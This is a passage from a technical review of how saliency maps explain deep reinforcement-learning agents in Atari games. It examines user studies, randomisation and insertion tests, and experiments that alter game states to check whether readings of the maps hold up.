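The score for selecting objects also has a problem, because the researchers had no independent record of what the network used and based the answer key partly on each agent's rewards. An agent rewarded for eating power pills need not be sensitive to the pills in the way a person would expect, so an accurate saliency map could still lead a viewer to an answer marked wrong. Huber and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that the maps had not helped people tell the agents' goals apart. A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition, the method behind Anderson and colleagues'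 bars.

### Identifying an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could use explanations to identify an agent's known goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each. Guessing would give 25% correct answers.

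| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent's behaviour in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Summary of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The saliency maps came from SARFA, a perturbation method introduced in *Explain Your Move* (2019) that aims to mark features that matter specifically to the chosen action. In that paper's studies with people, which used chess positions, SARFA's maps were easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps did not help people identify the goal.

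For the saliency maps, participants were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but only about 24% of those answers were correct. This supports the argument of *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation and not just ask them to rate it.

Towers and colleagues also reported that the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. They suggested that people and networks disagree about which features matter for a goal. That may be true, but the pattern is weak evidence, because random guessing among the four answers would produce the same result about 32% of the time. In 37 of 100 answers about the agent trying to lose a life, viewers said that it was eating dots, which is stronger evidence of a shared misreading.

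The task puts saliency maps at a disadvantage because they explain the next action, not a long-term goal. An agent whose goal is to die and one whose goal is to eat ghosts may both be sensitive to the nearest ghost, so accurate maps for the two could look the same. The poor result therefore shows that viewers could not infer goals from the maps, but it does not show that the maps were wrong about the network.

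### Convincing maps and faithful maps

A map can also help viewers without being faithful. Suppose someone paints a red patch on the nearest car in every frame of Enduro, without using any network. Many viewers would find these maps convincing. The maps might also help them predict when a good agent will steer, because good drivers steer around nearby cars. For this reason, Huber and colleagues warned in their benchmark of perturbation maps that user studies alone might measure only how convincing the maps look.

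To test whether saliency maps help participants by giving them information about the agent, a study could show some participants maps computed from a different agent. If those maps helped just as much, the benefit could not come from information about the agent being studied. Anderson, Huber, Towers and their colleagues did not include such a group.

The hint-pixel experiment avoids this problem because it compares maps with a hint that the researchers planted. However, the hint was unusually easy to find because it stood apart from the other objects and was enough on its own to determine the right action. A method can find a hint like this and still be wrong about everything else.

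For example, suppose an Enduro agent has learned to read a hint, and its actor gives nine raw action scores. Blurring the hint changes one score by 4, blurring a car ahead changes one score by 0.2, and blurring the mountains raises all nine scores by 0.15. Greydanus and colleagues' formula gives these saliencies:

hint: ½ × 4² = 8

car: ½ × 0.2² = 0.02

mountains: ½ × 9 × 0.15² ≈ 0.10

The map marks the hint about 80 times as strongly as anything else, so it passes the test easily. But it also marks the mountains five times as strongly as the car, although only the car affects the agent's preference between actions. In a game without hints, this error would dominate the map.

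Experiments with image classifiers confirm that success with obvious cues does not extend to subtler ones. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which one class always came with a planted cue: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Unlike the hint-pixel study, they also measured whether the networks relied on the cue. To meet their threshold for reliance, adding the cue to other images had to change the network's answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. In the ordinary networks used for comparison, it did so less than 10% of the time.

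When the researchers knew what to look for, gradient-based maps could find the tag and the stripes, but they were less effective for the blurred background. They also falsely indicated that ordinary networks relied on a cue. In a study with 200 people, none of the explanations helped participants detect the problem unless they had been told about possible cues. Even then, the saliency maps did not help, and the only effective method tests a network for a concept the user names in advance.

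The Enduro maps are harder to judge because viewers have no list of cues to check. The cars, the road edge and the horizon also appear together in most frames, unlike an isolated tag or hint.

Planted cues could still test the claim about the two streams. An experimenter could add to Enduro a lamp that lights up before a fixed bonus the agent will receive whatever it does, and an arrow that shows which steering direction will earn a small reward. The lamp would raise all nine action values equally. If the arrow pointed left and right equally often and the reward was the same in both directions, it would change which action is best without changing the average action value. After successful training, of the two cues, a faithful value map should mark only the lamp, and a faithful map of the centred advantage should mark only the arrow. Neither Greydanus and colleagues nor Rosynski and colleagues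 planted such a pair, so their results do not show whether the maps can separate value from advantage.

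## Automated tests that scramble the network or restore pixels

Two automated tests check saliency maps without human viewers or planted cues. In the randomisation test, a program replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and measures how much the map changes. In the insertion test, the program covers the whole screen, uncovers pixels from most to least salient, and records how the network's output changes.

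### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the randomisation test for image classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Compute the map of the trained network for one image.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until no learned weights remain.
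4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

If a saliency map barely changes after all the learned weights are replaced with random ones, it can't reflect what the network learned. Plain gradients easily pass this test on a very simple network. For example, with random weights of 0.4 and −1.1, the value map of the two-pixel road changes from (2, 3) to (0.4, 1.1).

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of maps in several ways, including rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from faintest to strongest, structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness, and a comparison of edge directions. They tested a large photograph classifier, which they scrambled in 17 stages, and smaller networks for digits and clothing. The plain gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however much of the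 network was random.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit's strokes.

The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no network at all. An untrained convolutional layer can produce this effect even with plain gradients. Take a row of pixels with a brightness of 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right. A filter with the random weights 0.7, −0.9 and 0.4 slides along the row, each result passes through a rectifier, and the output is the sum. Where the brightness is even, every rectifier is on, and each pixel's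 derivative is 0.7 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.2. At the edge, one rectifier receives a negative input and switches off:

0.7 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.26

The two pixels on either side of the edge each lose one term, so their derivatives become −0.5 and 1.1. The edge therefore stands out on the map even though the filter has learned nothing.

This matters for Enduro because the game draws only the edges of the road. Some of the road in Wang and colleagues' value map could come from the convolutional architecture rather than from training. A map from an untrained copy of their network would show how much, but they did not publish one. Their use of absolute values could also hide a difference between the trained and untrained maps. For two methods related to plain gradients, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird after scrambling many layers, although the signs of the map lost all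 correlation with the original almost immediately.

### Guided backpropagation in game agents

Rosynski and colleagues, who preferred guided backpropagation, concluded that the comparison with an edge detector does not seem to apply to game agents. They noted that the maps consistently marked most of the important objects throughout a video and had helped them find programming errors.

Their best evidence comes from an actor-critic agent for Seaquest that stayed at one depth and shot left and right. The critic's map marked fish at that depth strongly and almost nothing elsewhere. An edge detector would mark all the fish alike. Random weights could also make the marks uneven, because the layers after the convolutions have separate weights for each part of the screen, but the marks would be unlikely to favour the depth the agent defends. The evidence is limited to observations from selected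 frames, with no measurement over many.

Rosynski and colleagues also examined a Seaquest agent after 325 games, or about 250,000 steps, three quarters of which were random actions. The fully trained agent had played 5,300 games. In the early maps, marks were already starting to form around objects, most clearly with a modified version of Grad-CAM. The researchers took this as a sign of learning that appeared up to five times sooner than any rise in the score. However, an untrained convolutional network might mark the same objects. A map from before the first training step would have shown whether the marks came from training.

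They did not scramble the weights of a trained agent or measure how similar any two maps were, so their evidence does not meet the test that guided backpropagation failed. But it is a reason to run that test on game agents rather than assume the result for photographs carries over.

### Criticism of the randomisation test

The result for guided backpropagation may depend on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that a picture of a digit contains only the digit. A correct map and a map from a random network could both mark it, so their similarity would not show whether the method works. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients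 and guided backpropagation marked the espresso when the network was trained, but marked both photographs when it was random.

Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. An Atari screen also contains several objects, some of which matter more than others, so this result makes Rosynski and colleagues' position more plausible. But Yona and Greenfeld concluded that passing may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones.

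Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) identified two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The first is that noisy maps score well. Two unrelated noisy maps have a similarity close to zero, so a program that ignored the network and printed new random dots each time would get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which partly explains their good result. That result is therefore weaker support for the Enduro maps than it first appears.

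The second problem is that scrambling from the output down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after scrambling. Strong responses in those layers also tend to keep their greater influence when the weights above them are scrambled. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed a neuron with random weights. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In a dueling network, scrambling both streams would leave the shared image layers unchanged. If cars activate those layers strongly, a faithful map could still show cars, so its similarity to the original map wouldn't be a fault.

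Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on three photograph classifiers. They replaced the 30 most salient regions of each image with blurred patches, one after another, and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation found influential regions considerably better than plain gradients did. The randomisation test gave the opposite order. The occlusion test is also imperfect, because blurred patches make images unnatural. Binder and colleagues recommended using randomisation only to check whether a map depends on the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

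Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise. Gradient-based methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The other version avoids comparing maps altogether. It measures how much more disordered a map becomes once the whole network is random:

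score = (disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before

Disorder here means the entropy of the map's values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over their range. Hedström and colleagues scored ten methods this way, and none was consistently the best across networks and datasets.

### Randomising agents in four games

Huber and colleagues ran the randomisation test on Atari agents in their benchmark of perturbation maps. They trained a DQN for each of four games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders well, but Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, a game of jumping between ice floes, badly. The benchmark covers 1,000 states of each game and five methods:

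- Occlusion sensitivity covers square patches with a plain colour and measures the drop in the chosen action's Q.
- The blur method is the one that Greydanus and colleagues devised, with its formula summed over all actions.
- SARFA covers small circles and targets the chosen action.
- RISE covers the frame with many random masks and gives each pixel the average Q of the frames in which it stayed visible.
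- LIME divides the frame into irregular regions, blacks out different combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts Q from the regions left visible.

Scrambling the network changed most of the maps as much as it had changed those of the best gradient-based methods in classifiers. LIME's maps stayed similar on the measure that compares edges, but probably only because LIME always draws the same region boundaries for a given frame. More seriously, the blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. Replacing the blur with black circles didn't really help, but measuring only the chosen action fixed the problem.

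The formula itself suggests why. The output layer multiplies the last hidden layer by a table of weights W. If a blur changes the hidden layer by Δh, the all-actions saliency is ½‖WΔh‖². For random weights with a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and for *n* actions, its average is

½ · n · σ² · ‖Δh‖²

When the output layer is scrambled, the map tends to show how much each blur disturbs the hidden layer, regardless of how the network had learned to use that layer's features. If the trained network's map looks much the same, it also mainly shows this disturbance. This is another reason to be cautious about the mountains in Greydanus and colleagues' Enduro map.

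### Uncovering the most salient pixels first

Huber and colleagues used an insertion test to check whether the marked pixels are the ones that matter, which the randomisation test can't show. A program covers the whole frame, then uncovers 84 pixels (about 1.2% of the frame) at a time, from most to least salient, until the full picture is back after 84 steps. At each step, the program records the network's output for the action the network chose on the original frame. If the map ranks the influential pixels first, the output should rise early, and the area under its curve should be large.

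Huber and colleagues measured two outputs because a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. They used the Q-value to score how well a map identifies what matters to state value, and the advantage to score how well it identifies what matters to the choice of action. They divided each Q-value by its value on the original frame, because some Ms. Pac-Man states had values near 1 and others near 50. They didn't scale the advantage, so scores can be compared across methods but not between the two outputs.

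The table gives the average scores when the covering was black. It includes one of the three versions of LIME tested, and the last column is for maps of random numbers.

| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
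| Breakout, Q | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The ranking of the saliency methods depends heavily on which output they explain. SARFA came first for the advantage in three games and second in Breakout. For Q, it was near the bottom in every game, and in Breakout it did worse than random maps. Occlusion sensitivity was best for Q in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite but had the lowest advantage score in Breakout.

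None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the score on the screen, while maps from the other methods regularly did. SARFA is designed to leave out effects that all actions share, so this fits the idea that the displayed score affects the agent's estimate of value but not its choice of action. Wang and colleagues reported the same division in Enduro, where the value map marked the score.

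However, a high score for Q does not always mean a more faithful map. On the two-pixel road with a car just ahead, black pixels stand for empty road, and the agent chooses to steer. Removing the nearby car raises the Q-value of steering by 1.9, and removing the distant traffic raises it by 0.8, so an accurate map should rank the nearby car first. The table shows the outputs with both pixels covered, one uncovered, and both uncovered.

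| Pixel uncovered first | Q of steering | Advantage of steering over the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby car | 9.95, 8.05, 7.25 | −0.05, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Distant traffic | 9.95, 9.15, 7.25 | −0.05, −0.05, 0.75 |

The accurate order gives the larger area under the curve for the advantage but the smaller area for Q, because cars lower Q and uncovering them early lowers the curve. The insertion test gives higher scores to maps that put pixels with a positive effect first, so in Enduro it could give a value map a lower score for correctly marking traffic.

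Something similar may explain the very high scores in the benchmark. A curve that immediately jumps to the level of the original frame and stays there has an area of about 1, and random maps score about 0.5 in three of the games. Occlusion sensitivity's score of 5.65 in Frostbite therefore suggests that partly covered frames often had a much higher Q than the complete frame. The game would never draw such frames, so the network's response to them may have little to do with how it plays.

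The type of covering had as large an effect as the choice of method. When Huber and colleagues covered the frame with random noise instead of black, no method beat the random maps for the advantage in Frostbite or Space Invaders. Changing the colour that occlusion sensitivity uses from black to grey raised its Q score in Ms. Pac-Man from 0.54 to 2.98 under noise, but lowered it from 3.08 to 0.32 under black. Although they had tuned all the methods for this test, trying 4,918 combinations of settings, no method worked well throughout.

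The benchmark did not include gradient maps, a dueling network or Enduro, so it provides no score for Wang and colleagues' maps. The same test could be run on their network, with V and the centred advantage as the two outputs. A good result would show that the marked pixels affect those outputs, but not what the network represents them as. Suppose uncovering a patch around a nearby car restores the advantage of steering. The patch contains the car, some road and perhaps the road's edge, so the network might be responding to the car's shape, a bright spot in the player's lane, or a narrowing gap. Scrambling the weights cannot distinguish these possibilities either, because they all depend on learned weights.

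### Training on the pixels with the largest gradients

A recent method uses value gradients to improve an agent rather than explain it. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on recorded movements of simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, without specifying a task. They then tested the agents on tasks such as walking or flipping, without further training. Ordinary training on images often left the network sensitive to irrelevant parts of the image.

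During training, the program computes the gradient of the estimated value with respect to the image and masks all but the pixels with the largest gradients. The image layers are trained to produce features from the masked image that can predict the next image's features and the action that led to it. They are also trained on the same predictions from the full image, and β sets the weight of the masked version. In the walker tasks, the average return rose from 341 with β at 0 to 439 at 0.5, then fell to 396 at 1, so some emphasis on the high-gradient pixels helped, but too much reduced the benefit.

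Sun and colleagues also compared the full method with a version without this entire part of the training. Including it raised the average return from 345 to 439 for the walker and from 352 to 485 for a four-legged body, but only from 600 to 602 for a running cheetah.

These gains show that the selected pixels were useful for training, but not that the network had been using them. A mask that isolated the moving body would probably help even if it came from a simple motion detector. The experiments with β vary how much the masked images count, not how the program selects the pixels, so they can't separate the benefit of value gradients from that of masking in general. A comparison with masks of random pixels, or masks from another agent's gradients, would help separate the two. The training also pushes the network to rely on whatever the mask keeps, so it could cause a later match between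 the map and what the network uses, even if the original map wasn't faithful.

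## Changing the game to test what a map suggests

An insertion test can confirm that a patch of pixels affects an output, but the Enduro claim is about roads and cars, so testing it requires changing the road or the cars and recording how the network responds. Atrey and colleagues developed such tests for Atari agents after finding that researchers almost never ran them.

### A survey of 46 claims

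The survey began with 90 papers that cited gradient, perturbation, attention or object saliency maps. An object map is made by covering one whole object at a time with the background colour and recording how the output changes. Eleven of the papers used maps as evidence about what an agent was doing, and together those papers made 46 claims.

| Kind of map | Claims | Tested by experiment | Offer an explanation of behaviour |
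|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 0 | 19 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| Attention | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Object | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| All kinds | 46 | 3 | 40 |

All 46 claims equate the bright area of the map with what the agent focuses on. The 2016 claim about Enduro's value and advantage streams is listed as explained but untested.

Yang and colleagues made 17 of the 21 claims in the gradient row, and the other four come from three other papers. The lack of tested claims in that row therefore reflects the practice of only four research groups. But the other rows come from different groups, and those groups tested only three of their 25 claims.

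Two of those three tests changed the game. Raghuram Annasamy and Katia Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and repeated its old moves. Their Space Invaders agent habitually shot from the left end, which suited the usual triangular formation of aliens. When they inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the aliens. The third test, by Christian Rupprecht and colleagues, did not change the game. Their pictures suggested that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, and they confirmed in further games that it mostly died of suffocation.

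All three tests supported the claim. Researchers may be more likely to publish an interpretation that passes its test, so these results are weak evidence about the 43 untested claims.

### Changing pixels and changing the game state

The console stores Enduro's game state, which includes the position of each car, the bend of the road and the number of cars left to pass. A drawing routine turns this state into pixels, which the network turns into outputs. Gradient and perturbation maps change the pixels after they are drawn, so the network may receive a picture that no game state would produce. Atrey and colleagues instead change the state and let the game draw the new screen.

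They distinguish three kinds of change:

- A distortion alters pixels but not the game state. Adding faint noise to a frame is an example.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the game state but keeps the concept under study, as when someone mirrors a symmetrical playing field.
- A fat-hand change alters the concept too, or something else that matters. Moving the player to a new position is their example.

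Whether a change to the game preserves a concept depends on the claim being tested. For example, moving a hole in Breakout's wall from left to right preserves "hole in the wall" but not "hole on the left".

Atrey and colleagues also propose a standard form for claims:

{concept} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

To fill in the three slots, a researcher has to state a claim that an experiment could contradict. One claim on their list is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. They object that no observation could refute a misunderstanding. In the standard form, the claim could be that the agent represents divers and enemies alike and therefore fires at both equally often. An experimenter could check this by replacing a diver with an enemy at the same position.

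Atrey and colleagues ran their own experiments in Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games in which a program can set the position of every object. The network's weights stay fixed during a test. They reason that if the network represents a concept, the map should mark it similarly in every altered game that preserves the concept. They measured an object's saliency as the map's average brightness in a box around it.

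The agents played Breakout and Amidar. They were actor-critics, not dueling networks, with the image layers of the 2015 DQN, and were trained for 40 million steps. The experiments therefore test the kind of reasoning behind the Enduro claim, but not the claim itself.

### The Breakout tunnel

Greydanus and colleagues expected the places where their Breakout agent might tunnel through the wall to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the tunnel site suddenly became salient in the critic's map, and they described the agent as entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. This fits a popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels.

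Atrey and colleagues wrote the explanation in their standard form: the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it moves the paddle to send the ball there. They then shifted the whole brick pattern sideways in a frame where the tunnel was salient. The shift left the tunnel intact, so under this explanation its saliency should have hardly changed. But it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right.

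The paddle was on the right of this frame, so the map might have depended on the distance between paddle and tunnel. To check this, they moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well. They also mirrored the bricks alone, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together. The saliency still did not follow the tunnel. The tunnel and its position relative to the ball and paddle were therefore not enough to explain the original bright patch, and the tunnel's place on the screen had to matter too.

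This refutes the general claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are, but the agent might still identify its usual tunnel and aim at it. The layers after the convolutions have separate weights for each part of the screen, so an agent that always digs on the same side need not learn what a tunnel looks like on the other. Atrey and colleagues also measured only the saliency map, not how often the agent sent the ball towards the moved tunnel, so they did not test the part of the claim about behaviour.

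This explanation continued to appear after the experiment. In December 2020, Rosynski and colleagues wrote of a similar bright patch that their agent had "started to understand" where it had to shoot, but they did not test this by moving the bricks.

### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, the player has to cover every passage in a network while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps of Atrey and colleagues' agent nearly always highlighted the player, but to their surprise, the displayed score was often just as bright. The display earns the agent nothing by itself, but because Amidar is deterministic, the agent could use the score to track how far it has come along a memorised route. They hypothesised that the agent uses the score as a guide to the board and so follows similar paths in every game.

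They changed the displayed number in four ways while the agent played:

| Manipulation | Displayed score |
|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Set to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random | Set to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | Held at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
| Falling | Starts at 3,000 and drops by 1 to 20 at each step |

Atrey and colleagues averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps each. Play got worse to different degrees, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the normal game. They concluded that the maps do not determine the agent's behaviour, since saliency was nearly identical in good and bad play.

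They also correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. The correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 for object maps and from −0.10 to −0.02 for blur-based maps. For gradient maps, they were 0.281 with random scores, 0.286 with a fixed score and 0.261 with a falling one. The largest of these, 0.286, means that one quantity accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other.

Even this weak link may come from how they handled deaths. After a death, they set the saliency to zero and held the reward at its last value. An early death therefore lowers both quantities relative to the normal game, which can produce a positive correlation by itself. The published significance levels are also unreliable. The text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant, but the results table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values match a calculation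 that wrongly treats 1,000 successive steps as independent observations.

The maps marked the score, and changing the score changed how the agent played, so the agent did depend on those digits. Saliency can stay constant without the maps being wrong, because a gradient map measures how sensitive an output is, and a network can be equally sensitive to a correct number and a wrong one. The value map of the two-pixel road also stayed the same while V fell. The brightness of a map therefore doesn't show how the agent uses the score or how well it will play.

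It is unclear whether the agent uses the score to choose its route. Toybox can display a score of 3,000 at the start of a game, but the agent has never seen such a score there, and the unfamiliar digits could disrupt its play even if it doesn't use the score to navigate. A better test would display the score that normally appears 50 steps later. If the agent then made the moves it normally makes at that later point, the result would strongly support the hypothesis.

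In Breakout, a player who clears the wall gets a new one, and only the score distinguishes the second screen from the first. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016) had already warned, in *Graying the black box*, that an agent overfitted to the score might fail to apply what it had learned to the second wall. Their gradient maps of a DQN marked the score, which they took as support for this concern. They proposed training an agent that cannot see the score pixels.

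That proposal, to train an agent without the score, would test whether the agent needs the score to learn the game. The Amidar experiment changed the score during play, which tests whether a particular trained agent uses it. An agent could rely heavily on the score even if it could have learned the game without it.

Relying on the panel would not necessarily be a fault in Enduro, since the number of cars left to pass affects future reward. The Amidar result suggests that the bright panel in the value map deserves as much attention as the bright road, because a displayed number can affect an agent.

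### Enemies near and far

Of Atrey and colleagues' experiments, the last is closest to the Enduro claim that the advantage stream responds to cars immediately in front. In the Amidar maps, enemies near the player seemed to them brighter than distant ones. The corresponding claim is that the agent avoids nearby enemies because it has learned to identify them.

They recorded 1,000 frames of normal play and correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. If nearer enemies are more salient, the correlation should be negative. Then they moved salient enemies closer or farther away and recalculated the correlation.

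| Enemy | Object map, normal play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, normal play | Blur map, enemy moved | Gradient map, normal play | Gradient map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 | −0.055 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 | −0.145 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 | −0.113 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 | −0.087 | 0 |
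| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 | −0.076 | 0 |

The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit the published p-value of 0.35.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that an enemy's distance had no substantial correlation with its brightness in normal play and no causal effect on it. Their table supports the conclusion about causes better than the one about normal play. All five correlations in normal play are negative in both the blur maps (between −0.19 and −0.32) and the gradient maps (weakly), so nearer enemies did tend to look brighter. But when the experimenters moved the enemies, the pattern disappeared in the object maps and mostly disappeared in the blur maps. The pattern could have come from something that accompanies nearness in normal play, such as being in a particular part of the board.

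The gradient results for moved enemies are not usable as evidence. The slope, the correlation and the p-value are all exactly 0 for all five enemies, but a regression that finds no effect gives a p-value near 1, not 0. Most likely, either the measured saliency never varied or the calculation failed. The zeros therefore do not support Atrey and colleagues' suggestion that distance has no effect on gradient saliency.

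The distance measure is also a problem. It adds the horizontal and vertical gaps between player and enemy, but characters in Amidar move along passages, so an enemy one passage away can be close by this measure and still pose no immediate threat. An agent that tracks the enemies able to reach it soon could show the same weak correlations. The equivalent mistake in Enduro would be to count a car in the next lane as one the player is about to hit.

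### A Pong agent that follows its opponent

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) later found a clearer case of a plausible map and a wrong conclusion. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they trained Pong agents that choose moves using a readable decision tree. The tree receives objects and relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two paddles. In one example, the agent chose its move by comparing its own paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball.

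An agent can use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball because the game moves the paddle to follow the ball, with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%.

Ordinary deep agents had the same weakness. Their saliency maps marked the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible way of playing. But when the experimenters made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. A decision-tree agent trained without any information about the opponent did well in both versions, so the game was still playable.

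Hiding the opponent produces a screen the agents had never seen, and that unfamiliarity could account for some of the drop in score. A second version avoids most of this problem. The opponent stays visible but stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. Every object looks normal, and only the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle is broken. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six kinds of agent on this version. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

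| Player | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| Human participants | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random actions | −20.6 | −20.6 |

C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of DQN, while PPO and IMPALA train an actor and a critic. Five of the six agents lost badly to a motionless opponent, which should be easier to beat. IMPALA's score dropped only from 9 to 6, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable. IMPALA has a larger image network and a different training method, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of the two protected it.

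The maps in this case correctly showed that the agents depended on the opponent's paddle, but they could not show that the agents were using it as a substitute for the ball. An observer who expected a good player to watch all three objects had no reason to investigate further.

Enduro has similar pairs. Cars follow the road, so a line of distant cars indicates a bend almost as well as the road's edges do. A value stream that responds to one of these features might be using it to locate the other.

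### Altering a game through its memory

The source code of the original Atari games is not public, so experimenters change the games by overwriting the console's memory as they run. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presented a first set of 50 variations of 16 games. In Freeway, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars and cells 33 to 43 control their movement. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle twice, in cells 21 and 50. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step. Anyone who alters Enduro this way would have to find the cell that controls a car, rather than one that only holds a copy of the value.

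By 2025 the collection had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Blüml and colleagues focused on variations that should make a game easier, and checked this with 128 people. Each participant practised one of 15 games, then played the original and an altered version. Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. The agents' scores usually fell sharply, and even IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 games.

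In Freeway, the other game about traffic, parking every car raised people's average score from 17.7 to 35.8. But four of the six agents dropped from between 27 and 34 in normal traffic to less than 1. PPO scored 7.6, and only IMPALA improved, from 33 to 35.

Blüml and colleagues interpret such failures as evidence that agents rely on shortcuts. This is convincing in Pong, because the experimenters knew which shortcut to break. In Freeway, the agent may simply have learned to wait until the car ahead moves on, in which case it would wait forever behind a parked one. It would be responding to cars, as a saliency map might suggest, and would still score nothing. A drop in score can therefore show that an agent has not learned a general skill without showing that a particular reading of its map is wrong.

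Atrey and colleagues compared the saliency of an object before and after a change. The two studies of modified games did not, but they did measure behaviour, which was missing from the Breakout experiment. A good test of a map needs to measure both saliency and behaviour on the same altered screens.

### Untested readings continue

Researchers still interpret saliency maps without such tests. In October 2026, Saulières published a survey of more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, with a 2024 cut-off. Saulières notes that counterfactual explanations, which identify how the input would have to change for the agent to choose differently, are under-represented in the field.

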